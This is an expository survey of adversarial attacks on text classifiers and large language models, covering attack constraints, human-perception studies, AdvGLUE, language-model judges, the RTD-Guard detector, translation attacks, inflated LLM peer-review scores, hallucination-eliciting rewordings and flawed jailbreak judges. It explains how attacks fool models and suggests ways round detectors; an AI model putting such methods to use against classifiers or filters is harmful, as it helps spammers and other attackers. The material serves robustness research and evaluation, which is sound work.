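TFAdjusted's thresholds are averages, and some good edits fall below them. Hauser and colleagues found that replacements were more likely to preserve meaning as word and sentence similarity rose, but they found no score below which every replacement was bad. A strict filter therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is by excluding some real failures. The word filter is especially likely to do this, because it often scores a true synonym below another form of the same word.

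A success rate of about 10% can also be enough for an attacker. If a spammer has twenty differently worded messages, each with an independent 10.6% chance of yielding a successful edit, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. TFAdjusted's greedy search may miss adversarial examples that its constraints allow. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to existing synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, and leave open how BERT would do against careful paraphrases.

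"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" notes that some attackers need fewer or looser constraints. A spam message can contain "a grates" and still persuade someone to click, so a grammar check would exclude texts that work for the attacker. Such an attacker's success rate may lie between TextFooler's original rate and TFAdjusted's lower one.

In other settings, the usual constraints check the wrong thing. BERT-Attack fooled the detector of malicious web requests in *WADBERT* on 16.6% of requests in one dataset and 26.5% in another. The edited requests had average USE similarities to the originals of 0.92 and 0.97, respectively. Apart from TFAdjusted, few of the attacks on ordinary text require a higher similarity.

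But an edited malicious request must still work as an attack. One sample request has "or 'a='a" in the password field to try to change the command that the website sends to its database. Replacing "or" with "and", or deleting a quotation mark, would leave most of the request unchanged but could stop the attack from working. A sentence encoder can't check for this. The paper cautions that its similarity scores don't guarantee a valid request or a working attack, and it reports no test of whether the edited requests still worked.

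Some edits to a request are safe regardless of how similar the result is to the original. The order of the parameters normally makes no difference, so "id=123&name=John" and "name=John&id=123" do the same thing. Reversing the parameters lowered the accuracy of six other detectors by between 4 and 11 points on one dataset. For most of them, the new errors were largely false alarms about harmless requests, so the change would not have helped many attackers get past the filter. Still, a cap on the number of changed words could easily have ruled out this edit, which caused errors without changing what the requests did.

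When an edit changes the content of a request, researchers could send the edited request to a test copy of the website to see whether the attack still works.

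## What human readers make of attacked texts

Automatic constraints stand in for a reader's judgement, so the direct way to check an attack is to show readers its output. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about texts from nine word-based attacks. Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

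### How the survey worked

The attacks came from the TextAttack library with their default settings. They targeted DistilBERT models that classified IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The attacks succeeded 25,283 times, and the survey used more than 3,000 texts of at most 50 words.

In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant read five attacked and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and without the originals. For each review, they chose a label, judged the grammar, rated how clear the meaning was and decided whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. If they chose the computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. In the second part, they saw four more attacked reviews, learned how many words had changed and tried to pick them out. In the third part, they saw the same four reviews beside their originals and judged whether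 the edits had added grammatical errors or changed the meaning. In total, each participant saw one text from each of the nine attacks.

### How many attacked texts kept their label

In the paper's main result, readers would put 28.14% of attacked texts in a different class from the original. But they also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.22% of unaltered reviews. The 28.14% includes this ordinary disagreement, so the attacks account for about 17 points of it.

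The gap varies greatly between attacks. In the table, FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack, and Kuleshov is an early greedy attack named after its first author. The meaning ratings run from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
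| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

The four attacks with the highest label agreement did not differ significantly from unaltered text on this measure. Their order means little, because IGA's figure comes from only about 90 answers and has a margin of error of about seven points.

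BAE and CLARE scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although readers suspected their texts less often than those of most other attacks. Their masked language models can suggest antonyms, which TextFooler and the genetic attacks mostly avoid by using counter-fitted embeddings. This probably explains much of the difference. The particle swarm result is somewhat lower than the 72.0% in Zang and colleagues' own check.

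Most of these texts must have had only one or two readers, so the survey can estimate how often a reader will disagree with the original label but can't show which individual texts are invalid.

### Whether readers notice the edits

Readers thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, they would be right about 69% of the time on an equal mix of the two, the average of 60.33% for attacked texts and 78.57% for unaltered ones.

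A smaller test by Morris and colleagues produced almost the same figure. They showed judges a mix of real MR reviews and reviews edited by TextFooler, and the judges told them apart with 69.2% accuracy. With the strict constraints of TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Tighter limits on meaning and grammar also made the edits harder to notice, even though no constraint directly tested whether a text would look suspicious to readers.

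In the larger survey, readers suspected 86.8% of the attacked texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate at which they suspected unaltered reviews. In texts they suspected, they marked 45.28% of the changed words, and when they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

As the share of changed words rose, readers found the texts more suspicious, less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. That share did not correlate significantly with whether readers gave the original label, probably because which words change matters more than how many.

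The survey probably overstates how suspicious these attacks' typical output looks. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts to cover a wide range of edit sizes, up to 40% of the words. In the first part, more than three quarters of the TextFooler texts that readers saw had over 20% of their words changed. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on the same kinds of reviews, TextFooler changed between 6% and 17% of the words on average. FGA and IGA never change more than 20%, which gives them an advantage when the attacks are compared on suspicion and meaning.

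Language proficiency made almost no difference to the labels. Agreement with the original label was 72.4% for people with limited working proficiency in English, 72.6% for those with professional proficiency and 70.7% for native or bilingual speakers. The professional group suspected 64.6% of attacked texts, compared with 54.8% for the limited group and 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers. The paper treats this as better detection, but it doesn't report how often each group suspected unaltered texts, so the professional group may have been more suspicious of all texts. Native or bilingual speakers most often reported that an attack had added grammatical errors.

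One of the grammar results may be reversed. The paper reports that readers suspected attacked texts 44.6% of the time when they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of the time when they saw none. However, the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, readers actually suspected texts more often when they saw errors.

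This would also explain two odd results for individual attacks. CLARE has the highest reported error rate when readers saw the texts alone (53.8%) but the lowest rate of added errors when they could compare each text with its original (16.4%). BERT-Attack has the lowest rate in the first test (23.7%) and the highest in the second (55.4%).

### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

Readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the original label, but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost". In the study by Hauser and colleagues, only 24% of TextFooler's individual replacements passed as preserving meaning.

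These results are compatible because a sentiment label captures very little of a text's meaning. "A moving story with a sumptuous cast and a crafty ending" differs in meaning from the original, which called the cast "superb" and the ending "clever", but it is still a positive review. Most reviews also express their opinion more than once, so a reader can recover it from the words the attack didn't change.

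Suppose an attack makes four replacements in a review. Each has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning and a 4% chance (a figure invented for this example) of reversing the review's opinion. If the replacements are independent, the chance that all four preserve the meaning is 0.24⁴, or 0.3%, and the chance that none reverses the opinion is 0.96⁴, or 85%. An attack can therefore fail a strict test of meaning preservation almost every time, even though most readers would still give the review its original label.

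The survey's two questions also differed in what participants could see. They labelled a text without seeing the original, but had both versions when they rated how well the attack preserved the meaning. Someone who reads "crafty ending" alone has no reason to think of "clever", so they would miss a loss of meaning that is clear when the two are compared.

Whether an attack must preserve only the correct label or also the details of the text depends on its purpose. Preserving the label is enough for someone measuring errors in a sentiment classifier. A spammer trying to send people to a particular shop must also preserve the details. The gap between the two requirements is narrower in entailment tasks, where the label depends more on details.

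### AdvGLUE: keeping only what annotators agree on

Researchers who want a reliable test set can remove attacked texts that people label differently. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks cover sentiment, duplicate questions, and whether one text entails or answers another. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 attack methods, including TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the HowNet particle swarm attack and the controlled paraphrases of Iyyer and colleagues. It also includes distractions, such as a random web address added to a question, and examples that people wrote by hand.

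Wang and colleagues generated attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept a text only if an attack designed for one of these also fooled the other two. They then discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words and, for each sentence-level attack, kept the texts with the highest BERTScore similarity to the originals. Human annotators checked the remaining texts.

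At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The paper describes the other 90% as either changing the meaning or misleading people. These are not necessarily all invalid, because a text that splits annotators three to two may just be ambiguous.

A vote of four out of five is a demanding test. If each annotator independently agrees with the original label with probability p, the chance of passing is

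5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The voting rule would pass 90% of texts if p were 0.8878, the rate for unaltered reviews in the later survey, and 57% if p were 0.7186, the rate for attacked reviews. AdvGLUE's 10% pass rate is far lower, so the voting rule alone can't explain the difference.

Some of its tasks are harder than sentiment classification. The transfer test may also have favoured invalid texts. If an edit changes the correct label, every accurate model should change its answer, so the edit is more likely to count as fooling all three models than one that exploits a weakness in only one.

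The final set has 4,978 examples, including 747 that people wrote or designed. TextBugger's misspellings contributed 933, compared with 431 from TextFooler and 324 from BERT-Attack. This may be because misspelled words keep their meaning better, but the totals also depend on how many texts each attack produced and how many transferred.

### Whether edits have to go unnoticed

Many researchers count an edit as an attack only if it is hard to notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* calls this requirement necessary and explains that researchers measure it automatically because human checks are slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues argue that people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and syntax errors, so such edits would rarely work against a real system. They accept noticeable edits only for making a model more robust.

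Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly argue that fake news, phishing and hate speech have to get past a filter and then affect a human reader. In one published attack on a fake news detector, the edited story contained the names "Slut Tower" and "Donald Hobo". The detector failed to flag the story, but few readers would take it seriously.

Attackers don't always face a suspicious reader, however. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised work on defences for assuming that attackers must make tiny changes without naming a realistic case in which they would have to. They described five sets of rules for an attacker. They wrote mainly about images, video and sound, but the rules apply to text as well:

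| Type of input | What the attacker may do | A possible text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways nobody can detect | Add invisible characters to a message |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Reword a pirated article |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that looks real | Write a fake product review |
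| Content-constrained input | Submit anything with the required content | Write any advert for a particular shop |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Send random words that produce the desired output |

The main example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The streamer has to get past an automatic copyright check, but the viewers are on the attacker's side because they want to see the fight, and they will put up with obvious cropping or a large added border. In another example, someone posts compromising images of a person on social media. The images have to show that person clearly, but viewers have no stake in whether the poster altered the file.

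The rules also differ in where the attack starts. A spammer who needs to deliver one particular message has much less freedom than one who will accept any message that gets through. Most text attacks fit the first case, because researchers start with a fixed review or news story and edit it.

In 2022, Yangyi Chen and colleagues brought this challenge to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, which calls on researchers to rethink how they study attacks on language models. The dispute is also partly about what "imperceptible" means. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates edits that are hard to see from edits that keep the meaning. A synonym is visible beside the original word, so it can be imperceptible only in the sense that it keeps the meaning.

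Requiring edits to go unnoticed therefore makes sense when a person who might reject the text will read it, but makes less sense when readers want the content or nobody checks. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the right criteria depend on the threat. Even a wary reader is an unreliable safeguard. In their survey, about 40% of attacked texts raised no suspicion, and a moderator who removed every suspicious review would also have deleted a fifth of the genuine ones.

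### Language models as judges

Asking people about every edited text is too slow for an attack that tries thousands of candidates, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to decide whether a rewritten question still meant the same as the original. To pass, each question must entail the other. For example, "Who won the race?" and "Who won the race on Sunday?" fail because the second adds a detail.

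Two people then judged 150 examples by the same rules. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two judges agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the two people had a kappa of 0.634 with each other. If each judge accepted half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.680 would mean agreement on 84% of them.

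By this measure, the model agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. It could therefore replace one of them without an obvious loss, at least on this kind of question. But the annotators agreed only moderately, and matching that level of agreement doesn't make the model's decisions correct. Of the pairs the model accepted, one annotator rejected about 19% and the other about 11%.

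One published attack may be an example of such an error. It changes a question about the "total number of shares of common stock" to one about the "total number per share", which is a different quantity. If the judge accepted this pair, as the paper requires for a successful attack, it missed a change that a careful reader would catch.

The judge was still much stricter than a similarity score. In one test, a gradient-based attack could use only rewrites with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. It appeared to succeed on 80.0% of questions for Gemma 3 and 83.3% for Llama 3.2. The judge then rejected at least three quarters of these apparent successes because the rewrites changed the meaning, which cut the rates to 20.0% and 16.7%. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used only about 15 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

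These agreement figures come from questions put to a question-answering system, and a judge may do better or worse on film reviews or news stories. Equivalence is also stricter than validity, so a judge that tested TextFooler's output for equivalence would reject many reviews that readers still label correctly. Researchers can instead have a model label the edited text, as *LBA* does with GPT-4o, but the edit may fool that model too.

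A search that uses the judge's answers can select the judge's mistakes, because it tries many candidates and keeps the ones that pass. Agreement on a mixed sample of 150 examples doesn't measure how often that happens. A language model is useful for removing most of the bad candidates, but people still need to check a sample of the final texts, especially for a new task or attack.

### What automatic detectors pick up

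Detecting an attack is a different task from judging its validity, because a detector must tell whether a text has been attacked without seeing the original. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector from ELECTRA, a language model trained partly to spot words that another model had replaced. Word-substitution attacks make similar replacements, so *RTD-Guard* uses ELECTRA without further training.

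RTD-Guard gives every token a probability of being a replacement and masks the five highest. It then queries the victim model with the submitted and masked texts and calculates

S = [f(x)_c − f(x_m)_c]²,

where c is the label for the submitted text x, x_m is the masked text, and f(·)_c is the model's confidence in c. The detector raises an alarm if S is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of more than 0.3.

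In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the replacement words, the classifier assigned 96% probability to science and technology, which leaves at most 4% for world news. S is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25, well above the threshold.

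The table shows the share of attacks on AG News that two detectors caught when Zhu and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of clean texts. The perplexity detector flags texts that have high perplexity under GPT-2.

| Attack | Perplexity | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 69.5% | 97.5% |
| PWWS | 66.2% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 23.0% | 98.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 31.4% | 100% |

Perplexity-based detection did poorly against BAE and TFAdjusted, whose edits read more naturally. RTD-Guard caught nearly all of these attacks, although human judges had found TFAdjusted's edits hard to spot. Its advantage over people is that it also measures how strongly the victim model's prediction depends on the odd words. A clean text may contain a rare name, but masking the name usually leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

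Neither part of the method tests validity. If an edit replaced "perfect" with "dreadful" and the classifier correctly changed its answer to negative, masking "dreadful" could still shift the classifier's output enough for the detector to flag the text. The detector can also mask unaltered words. In the police story, it masked "chief" in "police chief" as well as the replacements.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem where attacks are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 incoming texts were attacks, RTD-Guard would catch nearly all 10 but also flag 99 of the 990 clean texts, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. A service could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more attacks.

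The attacks in these tests also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could search for replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural, or spread the effect over more than five tokens so that masking five would not undo it. Zhu and colleagues did not test either approach, nor did they test misspellings or full paraphrases. Their detector also needs a version of ELECTRA trained on the language of the text.

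## Other goals, and large language models as targets

Most of the attacks so far try to make a classifier give a wrong label. A researcher can change that goal and keep the rest of the attack. Morris and colleagues point out that TextFooler's search, substitutes and constraints can attack a translation model with a new goal function. Because the goal function also scores the candidates, changing it affects which edits the search keeps as well as when it stops.

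### Deleting words while the answer stays the same

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted as many words as they could without changing a model's answer. In one example, they gave a question-answering model a passage describing how the inventor Nikola Tesla used an investment from John Jacob Astor. They reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

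This attack is called input reduction. For a text x and a model F, the goal is to

minimise |x′| subject to F(x′) = F(x),

where |x′| is the number of words left and deletion is the only edit. At each step, the attack deletes the word whose removal lowers the probability of the original answer least. A beam search of width five looks for the shortest result. On average, it left 2.3 words of each question and 1.5 words of the second sentence in each SNLI pair.

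Input reduction removes a text's meaning without changing the model's answer, so it can't use the constraint on meaning that applies to ordinary attacks, which aim to change the answer. The result counts as a failure of the model only if the remaining words no longer support the answer, so Feng and colleagues tested people on the shortened texts. People's score on the questions fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100, and their accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. Their accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed (55.4% and 52.7%), probably because "neutral" is a sensible answer when the second sentence has almost no content.

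Input reduction also shows that deleting one word can change how important the others are. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion. TextFooler ranks words by nearly the same measure, but only once, so its early edits can make the ranking out of date.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about the shortened texts. The average question could now shrink only to 5.0 words before the answer changed, and accuracy on complete questions did not fall.

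### Forcing a different translation

A translation model has no fixed set of labels. If any change to the output counted as success, an attack could succeed by changing one "the" to "a". Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) therefore set two stricter goals in *Seq2Sick*.

The model writes its translation one word at a time and gives every word in its vocabulary a score at each position. Let s_t be the word at position t of the original translation, and z_t(w) the score of word w at that position after the attack. The first goal is that

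argmax_w z_t(w) ≠ s_t for every t,

so a different word must win at every position. To give the search something to follow, the attack minimises

L = Σ_t max{ −ε, z_t(s_t) − max_{w≠s_t} z_t(w) }.

If the original word scores 7 at some position and the highest-scoring alternative scores 5, that position adds 2 to the loss. Its contribution falls as the alternative's score rises relative to the original word's, and stops falling once the alternative scores ε higher, so the search can then concentrate on other positions.

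The second goal is that chosen keywords appear somewhere in the output. For a set of keywords K,

for every k in K, there is a position t with argmax_w z_t(w) = k.

Here the loss uses whichever position brings each keyword closest to winning, and skips positions that another keyword already occupies.

Seq2Sick is a white-box attack. It moves the input's word vectors along the gradient and, after each step, replaces them with the vectors of real words. A penalty on the size of the change at each word keeps most words exactly as they were. Replacing the vectors only at the end failed on all 100 texts in a keyword test on news summaries. These are the results for 500 short sentences, which average 11.5 words, translated from English to German:

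| Goal | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| A different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The first goal is weaker than it sounds, because a word can move instead of disappearing. In one attack that counts as successful, "Wasser" (water) is the fourth word of the original translation and the fifth word of the new one.

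Many of the edited sentences are also invalid. To make "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") appear in a translation, the attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes". A correct translation of the new sentence should contain "Hund", so only "sitzt" would be a mistake. In a test on news summaries, the attack changed "north korea is entering" to "north detectives is apprehended" so that the summary would include "police arrest". Cheng and colleagues checked meaning with a sentiment service, which found that only 2.2% of the edited news sentences had changed sentiment. That check would miss most of these changes, since a sentence about detectives can be as negative as one about North Korea.

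TextAttack's black-box version of Seq2Sick uses the same source of substitutes and the same kind of search as TextFooler, but it has a different goal and omits TextFooler's constraints on meaning and part of speech.

### Changing word endings

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, wanted to know how models cope with the English of people who speak it as a second language or speak a dialect. Their attack, Morpheus, changes only inflections, such as "struck" to "strikes". It looks for the text x′ that

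maximises L(y, f(x′)),

where y is the correct output, f is the model and L is its loss. For translation, an attacker can instead minimise BLEU(f(x′), y). BLEU scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

In one sentence about an Israeli air strike on a Syrian port, Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News". The French translation then described a visit by Nicolas Sarkozy to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

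The search is simple because an English word usually has fewer than five inflections. Morpheus goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in order and keeps the form of each that raises the loss most. If it reaches the end without making the model fail completely, it tries again from the last word to the first. Each new form must be the same part of speech as the original. A grammar constraint would rule out most of these edits, but Tan and colleagues want models to understand such sentences because real people write them.

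On an English–French test set, Morpheus lowered the BLEU score of one translation model from 43.16 to 20.57. Choosing inflections at random lowered it to 30.41. More than half of the drop therefore came from unusual word endings in general, and the rest came from the search.

Morpheus also lowered scores on question answering, especially for models trained with unanswerable questions. The score of one such BERT model on answerable questions fell from 81.19 to 57.47, while that of a BERT model trained without unanswerable questions fell from 93.14 to 82.79. One model answered a question correctly in its original form but predicted that it had no answer when it was changed to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"

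Tan and colleagues advise against guiding the search with the usual question-answering scores, because most edits leave these scores at their maximum and then one edit suddenly lowers them. The search would have as little guidance as a label-only attack has.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review if the user asks, for example, "Is this review positive or negative?" The model answers in ordinary text, and the service might not reveal the probability of each label. The attacker then has label-only access, but attacks such as LBA can still work.

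The answer can also vary between runs, because these models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called the temperature. If a model labels a review positive in 90% of runs, an attacker who submits it repeatedly will eventually see "negative" without editing anything. A researcher should therefore run both the original and edited texts several times and compare how often the model gives the wrong label.

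The instruction given to the model with each review is another possible target. Rewording it to "Does the reviewer like this film?" should not change the answer. Someone who submits reviews to a company's classifier normally can't edit the instruction, but a developer can test whether different wordings give the same results. A success rate measured with one instruction may not hold for another.

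*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) prompts the model for a label and a confidence, given as a percentage or in words, and uses the stated confidence in place of the missing probabilities. The attack then edits the text and discards any edit that breaks the constraints. For each remaining edit, it queries the model again and compares the new confidence with the original to decide whether to keep the edit.

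Suppose a model labels "A moving story with a superb cast and a clever ending" positive and states a confidence of 95%. After "sumptuous" replaces "superb", the label is still positive but the stated confidence is 80%, so the attack keeps the edit. "Excellent" might leave the confidence at 95%, so the attack would reject it. With the label alone, the two edits would look the same. (The figures are invented.)

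The method assumes that the model is calibrated, so answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The search, however, needs the stated confidence to fall as an edit brings the model closer to changing its label, which is a slightly different property. If the stated confidence were always 95%, it would give the attacker no guidance. The attacker must also be able to request the confidence, which someone sending messages through a spam filter usually can't do.

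### Raising the scores of a research paper

When a model writes a review of a research paper, there may be no single correct output. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, made the goal a higher score. They asked four language models to review papers submitted to a machine learning conference and to give each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity. With f_s(x) as the total of the eight scores, an attack on paper x succeeds if

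f_s(x′) − f_s(x) ≥ 1.

One extra point out of a possible 80 is therefore enough.

A whole paper has too many words to test, so the attack first has the model review the unedited version. The attack then edits only the parts of the paper whose word sequences also appear in the review. Lin and colleagues combined this step with DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PuncAttack and StyleAdv. PuncAttack inserts punctuation into words, and StyleAdv rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible.

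The table gives the results for GPT-4o on 523 papers and from a test in which 31 graduate students tried to spot the edits. The students first tried to tell an edited paper from an unedited one, then looked for the edited paragraph in a paper they knew had been attacked.

| Attack | Success rate | Average rise in total score | Chose the edited paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 90% | 4.41 | 62% | 96% |
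| PuncAttack | 87% | 4.05 | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 92% | 4.71 | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 89% | 4.65 | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | 92% | 4.73 | 73% | 21% |

Success rates across all four models, which also included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.1, were between 71% and 92%. BERT-Attack was the hardest to notice, but its 50% accuracy figure is based on few answers. Students said they couldn't tell which paper was edited in 72% of responses for that attack, and the accuracy figure must exclude these because the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

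The success rates may owe a lot to chance. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, so the same paper could get different scores in different runs. The attack tries many edited versions and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours lucky runs. With DeepWordBug, it made an average of 51 queries to GPT-4o. Suppose the edits had no effect at all, but a rerun had a 5% chance of raising the total by a point or more. The chance of at least one such rise in 51 runs would be

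1 − 0.95^51 = 93%,

which is slightly above the reported success rate.

Chance could also explain the size of the rise. If the variation between runs follows a normal distribution, the best of 51 runs will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation of two points in the total score would produce a rise of about 4.5 points. Lin and colleagues don't report how much the scores of unedited papers vary, so it is unclear whether two points is realistic. They found the rises statistically significant, but their test compared the original scores with scores the search had selected for being high. To settle the question, they could score each original and its final edited version several times and compare the averages.

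Some of the edits also change what the paper claims. BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which means the opposite. Its edited sentences still had an average BERTScore similarity of 0.98 to the originals. Misspellings are easier to judge, because they don't improve the research and so give a careful reviewer no reason to raise the score.

### Questions that lead to unfaithful answers

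Many systems have a language model answer questions from documents they supply. The model can still give an answer that the documents do not support. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* tests whether rewording the question can cause this. The attacker may edit the question q but not the document c. If G(q, c) is the model's answer, the attack succeeds when

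J(G(q, c)) = 1, J(G(q′, c)) = 0 and Eq(q, q′) = 1.

J is 1 if a judge finds the answer faithful to the document, and Eq is 1 if the original and edited questions entail each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite determines both values, so the constraint and the goal function depend on the same model.

The table shows the results of a search that used only the victims' answers. Language models proposed and checked rewordings, and the search kept those that led to the answers the judge scored as least faithful. FaithEval contains documents with deliberately false information, while ANAH-v2 has shorter documents and easier questions.

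| Victim | Faithful answers on FaithEval, before | After | Success rate, FaithEval | Success rate, ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 46.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 42% | 52.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 70.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 57.1% | 40.0% |

The models always chose the most probable next word, so random variation should matter much less than in the peer-review test. However, the samples were small. The paper reports using 100 examples per dataset, but every accuracy it reports for these five models is an even percentage, which suggests it used only 50. It tested mostly small, fast models and left larger reasoning models to later work.

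The large difference between the datasets is partly due to how faithfulness is defined. Suppose a FaithEval document states that water boils at 50°C. A model that answers 100°C is correct, but the test counts the answer as a failure because it contradicts the document. This scoring makes sense for a company that wants answers based only on its own files, but such a failure doesn't show that rewording the question made the model give a false answer.

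"Hallucination" also covers more here than invented facts. The paper used a language model to sort the failures from this search, and it classed only 10.7% as unsupported or made-up content. Faulty reasoning was more common, at 28.7%, and in 22.7% the target model refused to answer, hedged or claimed it lacked information. A refusal can be a serious fault when the answer is in the document, but it is much less likely to mislead the user than an invented answer.

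### When the judge makes mistakes

A program can check a wrong label exactly, but these open-ended goals depend on a judge that can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how much this matters in a related setting, where researchers test whether models will produce harmful material and an automatic judge decides if they have. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one such judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

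The paper then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges may be more accurate on outputs in general, because the sample included only outputs that had already been flagged. It therefore left out most of the clear refusals, which are easy to classify.

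Searching makes such errors more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and the attacker tries 100 of them, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One attack in the audit could try up to 10,000 outputs per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the paper corrected for false alarms.

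The correction is

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision,

where precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 50% becomes 40%. This removes false successes but does not add back any real ones that the judge missed, and people labelled none of the outputs that the first judge had passed as harmless.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Collecting several flagged outputs per request helped more, since they are less likely to all be false alarms.

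The judge in the hallucination study did much better when two people checked 150 of its decisions. On whether an answer was faithful, its kappa was 0.799 with one person and 0.860 with the other. Agreement was lower on whether two questions had the same meaning. Mistakes about meaning can also inflate the success rate, because an attack should count only if the question keeps its meaning.
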